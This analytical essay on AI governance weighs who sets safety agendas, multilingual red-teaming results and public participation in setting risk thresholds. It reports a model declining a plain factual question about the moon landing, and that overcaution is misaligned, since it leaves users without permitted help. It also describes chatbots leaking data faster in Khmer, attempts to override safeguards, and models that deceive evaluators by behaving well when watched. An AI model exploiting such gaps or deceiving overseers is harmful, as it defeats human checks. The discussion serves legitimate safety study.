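The philanthropic organisation Luminate came closer to the whole argument in 2023. Its *Media briefing addressing AI safety* criticised the Bletchley summit for both its focus on frontier AI and its limited attendance. Luminate warned that together these could confine the conversation about safe design to governments and big technology companies, and push aside harms that AI was already causing. But the briefing treats the topic and the guest list as separate choices. If the British government chose the topic first and then invited people who knew about it, a longer guest list might have changed little.

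### How far agenda-setters control which harms count

Companies have a lot of control over what their models do. Anthropic, for example, wrote a constitution to govern the behaviour of its Claude models. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) treats this document as a placeholder for governance structures that nobody has built yet. The paper also describes a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to decide the principles by which AI behaves.

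Companies also influence research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares work on generative AI from five companies and six leading American universities. The universities published 3,578 papers, which received 78,858 citations, while the companies published 1,527 papers, which received 119,845. That is about 22 citations per university paper and 78 per company paper. Other researchers clearly pay a lot of attention to what companies publish, but citations are an imperfect measure of control over the agenda, because researchers will cite the paper that describes a famous model regardless of what they think of the company's priorities.

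A seat on an official committee gives only limited influence over AI governance. The High-Level Expert Group only advised the Commission, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments later passed the EU's AI Act. People without a seat can also force an issue onto the agenda. Cath and Jansen describe how a Dutch coalition of civil liberties groups, a trade union and two authors sued the government over an automated system for detecting welfare fraud. The coalition won, and the judge found that the system conflicted with international human rights standards.

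So agenda-setters seem to decide by default which harms get attention. Outsiders can sometimes overrule them, but usually only afterwards. In the Dutch case, they had to do so with little information, because the government had disclosed hardly anything about how the system worked.

### Who sits at the table in 2025 and 2026

Cath's count describes one advisory group in 2018, and membership has changed since then, though not all in the same direction.

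The UN scientific panel draws its members from a much wider range of countries, but they are all scientists. In *Informal consultations with stakeholders* (2025), ARTICLE 19, the human rights organisation where Cath is now interim director of digital, had recommended a multistakeholder model for both the panel and the accompanying intergovernmental dialogue. In this model, governments share the work with groups such as companies and civil society.

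Civil society at least had access to the process. ARTICLE 19's *Global Digital Compact Townhall meeting* (2025) mentions extensive work since 2023 on the compact, the UN agreement that called for the panel. Consultation falls short of membership, but it is more access than the phrase "a narrow group" suggests.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, had a similar split. The Commission says 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including companies and civil society organisations. This process was far more open than a group of 52, but a few specialists still wrote the text.

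The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is narrower than anything Cath described in 2018. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it, but no university or civil society group did. The voluntary accord, which the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An elected president arguably represents Americans better than a campaign group does, but he doesn't represent the many people elsewhere who use these companies' models. The signatures also don't show whom the White House consulted beforehand.

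The international AI summits have grown much larger. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* reports that the February 2026 summit in New Delhi recorded 600,000 participants, but that critics said companies had captured it and civil society was physically excluded. TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* says that civil society organisations were excluded from the negotiating tables there and in Paris a year earlier. TEDIC is a Paraguayan digital rights group with an interest in the matter, but Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. They find that governments have gradually opened the summits to researchers and civil society, which has helped bring equity and inclusivity into the discussions, but that meaningful participation remains limited.

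Headcounts can also mislead in the other direction, by making a group look more independent of industry than it is. In *Your Thoughts for a Penny?*, Cath and Keyes describe companies' sponsorship of doctoral scholarships and joint research projects as a cunning investment. They draw on their own experiences as students, so they can't establish how common the problem is. But since companies do fund academic research, the 17 academics on the EU group were not necessarily a counterweight to industry.

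The claim that a narrow group sets the agenda is too broad in 2026, because many more people now attend meetings and submit comments than in 2018. But a small group, mostly specialists, officials and companies, still writes and signs the documents.

### From a narrow group to neglected harms

A narrow group won't necessarily neglect other people's problems. The EU's expert group is a useful test because Cath counted its members before it had produced anything. Four of its 52 members were from civil society, yet the requirements in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* covered many of the subjects one might have expected it to miss, including non-discrimination, accountability and even stakeholder participation.

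The group was less willing to rule anything out. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He complained in the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase. If he is right, the greater danger of a narrow group may be that it chooses a weak remedy for a harm, rather than that it fails to mention the harm.

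Cath's research on internet engineers gives some support to the idea that people attend mainly to harms they care about. Her doctoral thesis, *Changing minds and machines* (2021), studies the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. She found that its engineers took up human rights issues mostly when something threatened their own political commitments, and she calls their attitude "engineered innocence". But the IETF is only one organisation, and it doesn't regulate AI. To show that AI governance neglects harms because some people are left out of it, one would need examples of hazards that outsiders knew about and insiders overlooked.

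### Whether the neglected harms are safety failures

Even if harms do go unaddressed, whether they are safety failures depends on how safety is defined. In 2018, Cath's concerns included large-scale discrimination, threats to privacy, job losses from automation and AI systems that mirror American culture. Discrimination easily fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, since a fraud detector that wrongly singles out poor families harms them.

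The worry about American culture fits less well under AI safety. An assistant that treats American manners as normal may sometimes mislead a user in Nairobi, and preventing that would count as safety work. But the main complaint is that somebody in California decided what was normal, and that complaint stands even if no one gets hurt. If AI safety covers only catastrophes, hardly anything on Cath's list qualifies. Someone who prefers that definition can accept her whole argument about power in AI governance and still classify it as AI ethics rather than AI safety.

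A supporter of inclusion might object that narrow definitions of safety were chosen by a narrow group of people. That is plausible for the Bletchley summit, where the host government chose frontier AI as the subject. But a definition can be useful even if the wrong people chose it, so its origin is only a reason to re-examine it.

### Doubts about inclusion on paper

The last step in the argument is that wider representation would bring neglected harms onto the agenda. Cath's later work suggests that she would find this step the hardest to accept, although it sounds like the easiest.

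In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki launched algorithm registers, public websites that listed AI systems the cities used. Floridi, one of Cath's co-editors in 2018, praised them. He argued that cities would use AI better simply because someone might be watching. Cath and Jansen replied that there was very little to watch, since the two registers had only eight entries between them. Helsinki's five were mainly about chatbots, while Amsterdam's three covered parking control, the sorting of complaints about public spaces, and illegal holiday lets.

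Listing a system was voluntary, and neither register included welfare or law enforcement, where automated systems have often discriminated. Amsterdam's entry for a crowd-monitoring experiment also did not mention that the police were testing facial recognition in the same places. The city later removed the entry from the register's homepage, and Cath and Jansen could not establish why.

They call this "ethics theater", by analogy with security theatre, visible precautions that make people feel safe but protect them very little. A register informs residents about a system only after the city has decided to use it, so it bypasses the question of whether the city should use it at all. Open Future's *Friction in AI Governance* (2024) applies the same criticism to "participation washing", where organisations consult people without letting them affect the outcome.

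*Dutch Comfort* is a commentary rather than a study of what the registers achieved, and Cath and Jansen concede that it was too early to assess any benefits. Their conclusion that AI is "rarely the right means to deliver public services" goes well beyond what eight entries could show.

Later evidence supports part of each side's case. Nieuwenhuizen (2025) found in *Algorithm Registers* that public organisations disclose information selectively, and that watchdogs and oversight authorities do not currently find the registers useful. But registers may have a disciplining effect on the organisations that have to fill them in, which is close to what Floridi predicted.

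The IETF poses a harder problem because it lets people take part in decisions, not just read about them. Anyone may join, much of the work happens on public mailing lists, and participants hum instead of voting. Yet according to research by Cath and Floridi, cited in *Human rights in the Internet Engineering Task Force*, most participants in 2017 were white, Western men who worked for large companies.

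Cath spent three years observing the organisation and carried out 65 interviews. In *The Enemy is us*, her slides for a talk to network operators, Cath (2021) explains the contrast as a "conflation of procedural openness with cultural accessibility". One woman told her she was tired of being mistaken for someone's wife and of being shouted down when she asked a valid question. In the AlgoSoc interview, Cath recalls a similar experience from when she was assisting her professor at the EU's expert group. A company representative praised diversity on stage and then asked her whether she was her supervisor's secretary.

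In *What's Wrong with Loud Men Talking Loudly?*, a 2020 post on Hackcurio, Cath calls the IETF's lack of diversity "a direct function of the IETF's culture". Her interviews show that the culture puts some people off, but they can't show that it explains the whole imbalance. For example, most charities can't pay staff to spend years on standards, as large companies can, and politeness would not change that.

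Supporters of open standards also dispute how much power the big companies gain. Nottingham (2026), in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, argues that open processes expose these companies' proposals to scrutiny from competitors, technical experts, civil society and sometimes governments. This may well be true, and it gives open standards an advantage over a document that six companies sign at the White House. But the scrutiny only helps if the people who would notice a particular harm are still taking part.

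In *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally*, Cath (2026) links these findings to regulation, because the EU increasingly leaves regulatory goals to standards bodies. The AI Act does this by relying on technical standards to turn legal duties into practical requirements. A nurse who speaks Tigrinya might be free to join a committee on medical AI and know which mistranslations are dangerous. She would still need an employer willing to pay for her time, enough knowledge of the jargon to follow the drafts, and fellow members who don't interrupt her.

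The argument therefore needs a more demanding final step, which is to give affected people enough money, time and influence to change decisions. Cath makes a similar point in Response-ability.tech's *Engineering cultures and internet infrastructure politics with Corinne Cath-Speth*, where she calls for a "balanced and well-resourced counter-power" to the companies steering the future of the internet. Supporters of expert governance could accept much of that, since a well-funded regulator is also a counter-power, even with no patients on its board.

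## Representation: whether missing groups mean missed hazards

Cath's work leaves open whether the people missing from AI governance know about hazards that insiders overlook. A common argument is that they do, because some hazards are visible only to the people exposed to them, or to them much sooner. The people who choose what to test often have similar training and live in similar places, so they tend to overlook the same hazards. On this argument, a safety process made up only of such people will miss hazards that a more representative one would catch.

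This argument from knowledge should interest anyone who wants to prevent harm, even someone who cares little about democracy. It can also be tested, because if it is right, new groups will find hazards that the old ones didn't.

### Who sees which hazards

Orembo distinguishes between model risks and deployment risks. Model risks come from what an AI system can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone build a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how a system interacts with the institutions that use it and the society around them. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance and a digital identity scheme that citizens can't realistically refuse. A laboratory in London can look for model risks in-house, but a deployment risk may not exist until the system is used in a particular country.

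She also suggests why competent specialists might overlook deployment risks. Safety proposals often take for granted working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity, and a press able to expose failures. A company's transparency report, for example, protects people only if someone, such as a journalist or regulator, can act on it. This blind spot seems plausible, because people seldom think to list conditions they have never had to live without. However, Orembo gives only examples, so she shows that such hazards exist but not how many of them specialists miss.

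In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 AI experts and practitioners in San Francisco. The proceedings of this Columbia Convening, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), give four reasons for seeking collective input on safety:

- It brings out local knowledge and real-world failures that developers have been known to miss.
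- It offsets the conflicts of interest and biases of any one group.
- People affected by AI systems should have a voice in how others develop and oversee them.
- It supports public laboratories and independent researchers, so that a few large companies don't hold all the knowledge.

Only the first of these is the argument from knowledge. An independent inspector could provide much of the benefit claimed in the second, and the third would hold even if the public never found a hazard. François and colleagues also accept that existing lists of AI harms probably over-represent developers' views, though they used those lists as a starting point. They add that safety discussions concentrate on people who use AI systems and neglect other people the systems affect. Car safety has the same problem, since a standard can protect drivers well without protecting pedestrians.

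In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) makes the strongest claim, that people in the Global South have legitimate expertise in interpreting harms and that people distant from a risk cannot define it adequately. For example, South Africa's smart identity card reminds some citizens of the population register that the apartheid government used to segregate them by race, a connection a foreign designer might miss. Png also mentions companies that test early software in countries with weak legal protection, and data-labelling workers whose employers withhold their pay. The people affected by these practices will usually know about them first.

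"Cannot" is too strong. Png warns against applying an algorithm trained on North American traffic to Central America, Africa or Asia, but a competent engineer in Toronto could see the problem by asking where the data came from. Some people within a country also know more about a harm than others. Png describes how the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took the Kenyan government to court over its digital identity system. A minister representing Kenya at a safety meeting might not have mentioned the case.

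### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why shared blind spots could matter so much. Suppose that a hazard lies in a blind spot shared by all the usual reviewers with probability *c*. If it lies outside the blind spot, each reviewer misses it with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that all *k* reviewers miss it is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*k*

Adding reviewers of the same type shrinks the second term but doesn't change *c*. The table compares four teams when *q* is 0.5 and an outsider misses half of all hazards, whether inside or outside the insiders' blind spot.

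| Review team | Hazards missed if *c* = 0.2 | Hazards missed if *c* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar reviewers | 22.5% | 5.1% |
| Six similar reviewers | 21.3% | 3.5% |
| Ten similar reviewers | 20.1% | 2.1% |
| Five similar reviewers and one outsider | 11.3% | 2.5% |

One outsider is far more useful than five extra insiders when the blind spot is large, but slightly less useful when it is small. The two options are equally useful when *c* is a little under 3%, and nobody has measured *c* for AI safety.

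The outsider in this example is also unusually helpful. An outsider who noticed only a tenth of the hazards in the blind spot, and half of the rest, would reduce the total missed to about 19%. The calculation treats all hazards as equally serious and leaves out false alarms. It also counts a hazard as caught once anybody notices it. If the insiders acted on only one in five of the outsider's findings, about 20% of hazards would still go unaddressed, and hiring five more insiders would have worked about as well.

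The formula does not require the outsider to be an affected person. A physiologist on a team of engineers would help just as much if the team's blind spot were physiology. So the calculation supports having reviewers with different blind spots, but the case for including affected people in particular still depends on showing that they see hazards that specialists of every type would miss.

### What multilingual testing has found

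Some of the best evidence comes from Singapore. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge, in which people look for ways to make a system fail. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, took part, and another 308 people joined online. They tested four language models for cultural stereotypes, in English and in regional languages, while acting as ordinary users with no bad intentions.

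Participants at the in-person event submitted 2,209 answers that they thought were biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted answers and English for 30.6%. These percentages are shares of what people found, not failure rates for each language. They depend partly on how well the participants spoke each language, as IMDA acknowledges, and presumably also on how hard they tried in each. The exercise had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the 1,335 answers the developers' own testers would have found.

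Before the testing, the organisers asked the experts from each country which types of bias worried them most, and the answers may be more informative than the testing itself. The Indian experts named caste, which wasn't among the nine categories that the organisers used to compare countries. A sociologist in Chicago could also have suggested caste. But IMDA notes that the popular tests for bias in AI have minimal coverage of regional biases, so it seems that specialists who could have thought of these biases mostly didn't.

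Two years later Singapore repeated the exercise to test a different hazard, AI applications leaking confidential data. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries attacked simulated applications in English and regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that the applications tended to leak data more quickly in languages nobody had tuned them for. One participant needed more than an hour to succeed against an application in English but succeeded at once in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. This is only one case, but GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* says the full report found the weakness more pronounced in regional languages generally.

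The international network of AI safety institutes has run a more controlled comparison, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The institutes jointly tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They produced more than 6,000 translations of English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's safeguards. Another language model judged the answers, and then people who knew each language checked its judgements.

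The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Mandarin Chinese and Japanese also lagged, so the problem isn't limited to small or poor language communities. In Kiswahili, Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave partly harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative because they analysed only one run per language and had few annotators. Both models are also well behind today's best.

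A gap of this size is worth fixing, but it doesn't suggest that the usual tests are worthless outside English. Translating a test, though, can only show whether known hazards are worse in another language. All five categories came from existing English datasets, so a danger their designers never imagined would be missing from the Kiswahili version too. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture rather than translating them literally, but some of their own prompts mentioned Japanese media figures and are probably a poor guide to what a Kenyan might ask.

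### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

A case from outside AI better shows what exposed people can know. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep. Officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks because their scientists were relying on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which bind it tightly. In the acidic peat of the hills, it remained available to plants, so the sheep kept eating it. Some farms were still under restrictions more than twenty years later.

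The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described the episode in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). In one experiment, scientists spread a mineral that absorbs caesium on fenced plots and planned to compare the sheep grazing on them. The farmers objected that hill sheep normally roam freely and would lose condition if fenced in, which would spoil the results. The scientists went ahead, but later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

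The farmers knew something important because of how they lived, and they corrected the treatment of the sheep. But farmers can't see caesium, so it took measurements to reveal the mistake about the soil. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), argued that the farmers were experts without certificates. If so, the case supports consulting people with relevant experience, such as a nurse who works in Tigrinya, but gives little reason to expect the same insight from randomly chosen members of the public.

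### Testers without seats

Supporters of expert governance can accept all of this evidence and conclude instead that if an application leaks data in Khmer, its developer should hire Khmer speakers to test it. The participants in Singapore found hundreds of failures without any say over whether companies could release the models. Many were also specialists, and IMDA describes those who came in 2026 as experts with backgrounds in areas such as AI research, cybersecurity and linguistics.

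I think this objection is mostly right about hazards that people already know to look for. The difficulty is deciding what to look for and what to do with the results.

Better sampling helps only if the people reading the results look at each group separately. Suppose that Tigrinya makes up 0.5% of a translation service's traffic and that every Tigrinya translation is wrong. The service's overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, which a manager could easily mistake for noise. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of AI models often hide failures in this way, and that developers make things worse by discarding examples on which annotators disagree. In its pilot study, four models responded to 91 invented prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement among the people affected or missing information. Only 13.7% of the responses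 handled the difficulty properly. This shows that ordinary scores can conceal a problem, but Bao and colleagues wrote the prompts to be difficult, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real users encounter one. Statisticians could also report results by group without giving any of those groups a role in governance.

The choice of what to look for is harder to delegate. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, separate the authority to decide what counts as harm and how to score it (framework authority) from the authority to contribute tasks, data or languages to a framework somebody else has set (content authority). A hired tester normally has only content authority. If a company hires a Kiswahili speaker to check whether a model will explain how to commit a crime, it might not ask her whether local money-lenders are using the same model to refuse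 loans.

Kenya is the only African member of the network of safety institutes. In the multilingual test, its staff checked answers in Kiswahili, while Singapore ran the models in every language. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later exercise that tested AI agents in English and eight other languages. Kenyan researchers built new tasks for it about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models in either exercise. They also examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access behind it were at most partly independent.

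Kenya moved from checking other people's questions to writing some of its own, without its representatives having to outvote anyone. Adan and colleagues studied who had authority and didn't measure how many hazards each arrangement found. An evaluator who can't repeat a test or choose the next one will plausibly find fewer hazards, but a larger budget for Kenyan specialists would address that without involving the general public. Orembo, who wants a regional safety institute, likewise writes that Africa "does not simply need a seat" at existing tables.

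The evidence supports asking open-ended questions more strongly than giving people seats. In Singapore, the organisers asked people what worried them before deciding what to test, and caste came up. A company or regulator could do this regularly, and pay people properly for their answers. The case for a seat is that organisations often don't ask, or ask and then ignore the answer, as the scientists in Cumbria did. A farmer on the committee that approved the experiment could at least have made them give a reason for going ahead. A separate problem is who should decide when people agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk to accept.

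### Simulated participants

A cheaper idea is to ask a language model to imitate the missing people. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 16 proposals to replace human participants in research or product development with AI. Fourteen mention gains in speed and scale, and eight mention lower costs. By one proposal's estimate, simulated workers would cost about a thirtieth as much as people recruited through a standard online platform. Making the data more diverse is also a goal of half the proposals.

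Agnew and colleagues object that replacing people with simulated participants conflicts with the reasons for involving them. A simulated person has no interests to represent and gains no influence over the product. Researchers also lose the understanding that comes from talking with someone who can surprise them. Their sample isn't exhaustive, and their argument is mainly about values. Someone who only wants to find hazards could reply that a simulated person doesn't need interests to help find them.

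A more serious problem for finding hazards is that a simulation may miss the same errors it is meant to find. A model that confuses antibiotics with insecticides in Tigrinya is a poor stand-in for a Tigrinya-speaking patient, because it probably won't detect the mistake. In the calculation above, a thousand simulated patients might reduce *q*^*k* almost to zero without changing *c*. Simulation should work best for groups for which the model was trained on plenty of accurate text, and those are probably not the groups that developers overlook.

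The multilingual test offers some indirect evidence. Its organisers compared a language model's judgements with those of human annotators, and concluded that the model was promising as a first check but that people were still necessary, especially for subtle harms. Newer models may be much better judges. It would be useful to have simulated and real members of a group review the same hazards, and to count what each missed. Until somebody does this, it seems reasonable to use simulated participants to generate ideas for tests, but not as a replacement for asking people.

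### The Hong–Page theorem

Supporters of inclusion sometimes claim that a mathematical theorem, published by Lu Hong and Scott Page in 2004 and often summarised as "diversity trumps ability", has settled the matter. The theorem concerns problem-solvers who search for the best of many possible solutions. Each has a search method and gets stuck when it finds no further improvement. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a group chosen at random from a large pool will almost certainly do better than a group of the best individual performers.

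This happens because, if the pool is large enough, the best performers are nearly identical and all get stuck in the same places. The random group includes people who get stuck in different places and can help one another along. Hong and Page also assume that everyone agrees on which solutions are better, and that somebody in the pool can improve on any solution short of the best.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that the theorem is trivial when stated plainly and doesn't support the social conclusions people draw from it. The assumptions do contain most of the result. If the experts are copies of one another, and someone in the pool can always improve on their answer, bringing in other people will help. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) used less random problems, where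 a method that worked in one place was likely to work in another, and found that groups of the best performers could do better than random groups.

The theorem is also about methods of searching, which may have little to do with nationality, sex or income. An engineer from Nairobi and one from London who learned from the same textbook may get stuck in the same place. So the theorem can't show that a more representative safety committee would find more hazards. The blind-spot calculation can't either, because I assumed the blind spot. Both make the argument from knowledge clearer, but the evidence for it has to come from cases like caste and Khmer.

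### Deception and loss of control

Almost all the evidence for this argument concerns deployment risks and safeguards that fail in particular languages. None of the multilingual exercises set out to test whether a model was deceiving its evaluators or could escape human control. Orembo calls these risks legitimate concerns but doesn't claim that African participation would help detect them.

There is little reason to expect that including more groups would help reveal a model's deception. The Cumbrian farmers had spent their lives with sheep, but nobody has comparable everyday experience of a model that hides its aims. If the model behaves well whenever anyone is watching, its users will see the same good behavior that the laboratory sees. Suppose six reviewers share no blind spots, but each has a 95% chance of missing the deception. All six will then miss it about 74% of the time, wherever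 they come from. If a better technique for examining the model's internal workings cut each reviewer's chance of missing it to 50%, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time.

Safety researchers may also share blind spots about deception, since many read the same papers and some test their own employer's models. The obvious remedy is to bring in people who would look for it differently, such as fraud investigators or researchers from a rival laboratory. This would add useful diversity, but it would not represent the people affected.

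Languages might matter in a more limited way. A system that monitors an agent's messages could be worse at detecting problems in Khmer than in English, just as the applications in Singapore were worse at protecting data. The same weakness could help someone misuse a powerful model, even if they don't speak Khmer, because translation software is free. A laboratory worried about catastrophe therefore has good reason to test its safeguards in many languages. It needs people who speak those languages to do this, but they don't necessarily have to represent the groups that speak them.

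## Participation: who decides how much risk is acceptable

Testers can measure how often a safeguard fails in Khmer, but someone still has to decide how many failures are too many. Suppose a health service allows its translation software one dangerous error per thousand leaflets. If 2% of the leaflets are in Tigrinya and those in other languages are all safe, the software meets the limit even if one in twenty Tigrinya leaflets could hurt somebody. The service could set a separate limit for each language, but Tigrinya speakers might then wait years for any leaflets.

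Setting any safety threshold means deciding how much risk is tolerable and who has to tolerate it. Measurement alone can't determine the answer, which also depends on how people value the benefits and compare harm to one group with harm to another. According to the argument from values, the people who bear the risk therefore have a claim to share in the decision. Unlike the argument from knowledge, this argument would hold even if specialists already knew about every hazard.

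It is hard to deny that deciding how much risk is acceptable takes more than measurement. Wang (2024) notes in *Contesting AI Safety* that conventional safety science aims to minimise risk, but risk rarely reaches zero, so somebody has to choose how much to accept. It is easier to dispute that the people exposed to a risk should help make that choice. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but few people think pedestrians should help set speed limits other than by voting.

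The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made an early version of this argument about AI in "AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science* in July 2023. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* summarises the article as a case against a narrow technical approach and for studying AI's risks within the social systems around it. Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024) quotes its claim that companies and others use unchecked technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. The article continues: "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too." This sentence concerns what safety should protect, and the article's title raises the further question of who should set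 the thresholds.

Later writers answer this question more directly. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Right to AI" that includes public involvement in "determining acceptable risks", based on the democratic principle that people should have input into public decisions that affect them. A workshop that Lazar co-organised was more cautious. According to Stanford Ethics in Society, much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, but questions remain about what role they should have.

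### Right decisions and legitimate ones

Participation might make a decision more likely to be right, or it might make the decision legitimate, so that the people bound by it have reason to accept it. Writers often don't distinguish these benefits. The Knight First Amendment Institute, for example, says that the expertise needed to reduce harms "effectively and legitimately" often lies outside AI companies. But a decision can have one of these qualities without the other, as when a fair vote produces a terrible limit on risk or an official imposes a good one that nobody agreed to.

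Setting a threshold involves several judgements, and participation helps with them in different ways. Specialists are usually better at estimating how often the translation software will make a mistake, but patients may know more about how bad each mistake would be. An official might regard a wrong appointment date as trivial, but it matters a lot to someone who walks for a day to reach the clinic. If the official asks patients and corrects the limit as a result, participation has improved the decision.

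Someone must then decide how many errors are worth accepting to get leaflets sooner. Two patients who know all the facts can disagree about this without either being mistaken. Participation can give the patient who loses the argument a reason to accept the result, even if there is no right answer to find.

Better decisions directly improve safety, because a limit based on a poor understanding of the harm will allow too much of it. Legitimacy matters to safety when it changes what people do. For instance, nurses might ignore a limit they think is unfair, and then it protects nobody. When legitimacy doesn't affect behaviour, it is still valuable, but it doesn't prevent harm.

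People also use "safe" to mean "safe enough". An official who calls the software safe is making a claim about its error rate and also claiming that the remaining errors are acceptable. Patients can fairly ask who decided that. A legitimate process makes the second claim more credible, even if the number of injuries stays the same.

*What are human values* (2024) describes an experiment in which a representative sample of 500 Americans considered which values should guide an AI's answers to three divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the result was fair even if the group had not judged their own value the wisest. This is strong evidence that the participants saw the process as legitimate, but it doesn't show whether the AI's advice improved. Another result is relevant to quality, because the process often favoured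 the values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had labelled them as experts.

### Arnstein's ladder

The legitimacy that participation can give depends on how much power the participants have. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who worked on American urban policy, described eight levels of citizen participation as the rungs of a ladder. She called the bottom two non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. The table applies them to the health service.

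| Rung, from the bottom | Arnstein's group | What the health service might do |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Non-participation | Appoint patients to a panel just to claim their support |
| Therapy | Non-participation | Hold sessions to cure patients of their distrust |
| Informing | Tokenism | Publish the error rate in each language |
| Consultation | Tokenism | Ask patients how many errors they would tolerate |
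| Placation | Tokenism | Give patients two seats on a board of twelve |
| Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate the limit with a patients' organisation |
| Delegated power | Citizen power | Let a board with a patient majority set the limit |
| Citizen control | Citizen power | Hand the translation service over to patients |

The city algorithm registers that Cath criticised belong on the informing rung. The ladder ranks power, not the quality of decisions, so a higher rung isn't necessarily safer. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) uses the ladder sensibly. It doesn't claim that any one rung is correct, but asks every proposal to specify its rung and justify the choice.

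Most participation in AI seems to sit low on the ladder. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives. The vast majority consulted particular communities about narrow details of implementation and gave them no real power to decide. The post doesn't give an exact count, so "vast majority" could mean 60 or 79, and it doesn't explain how the reviewers chose or classified the initiatives.

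*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) cites interviews with AI practitioners which suggest that commercial laboratories prefer quick consultations on narrow questions. The public rarely helps decide what problem a product should solve.

Giving participants more control is expensive. The OECD post also describes a voice-based system for reporting crises in Malawi. Its developers are designing it so that community councils will oversee data, model updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. It is too early to tell whether the councils will choose better limits than the developers would have.

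### Anthropic's public constitution

In the best-documented experiment on a model, run in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write principles for a chatbot. The experiment used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to judge and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes each step.

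The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region but not necessarily by race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. They excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that the training method could not satisfy.

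The researchers chose statements for their support across groups of participants, not just their overall popularity. Software sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. One that 95% of one group and 60% of the other support scores only 0.57, although if the first group is twice as large, about 83% of all participants support it. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement would have entered the constitution.

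*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is only partly fair, since the scoring gives the smaller group as much weight as the larger one, but a minority spread thinly across both groups could still lose every vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that the process offers no formal guarantees, and suggests treating the choice of principles as an election with many winners. Some voting rules for such elections guarantee a share of the seats to any minority that is large and united enough, and could similarly guarantee it a share of the principles.

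Huang and colleagues then trained one model with the public's constitution and an otherwise identical model with Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its instructions were about what to do than what to avoid.

The public and standard models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. It also gave substantive answers to controversial factual questions more often. For example, it explained why scientists think the moon landing was real, while the standard model declined to answer.

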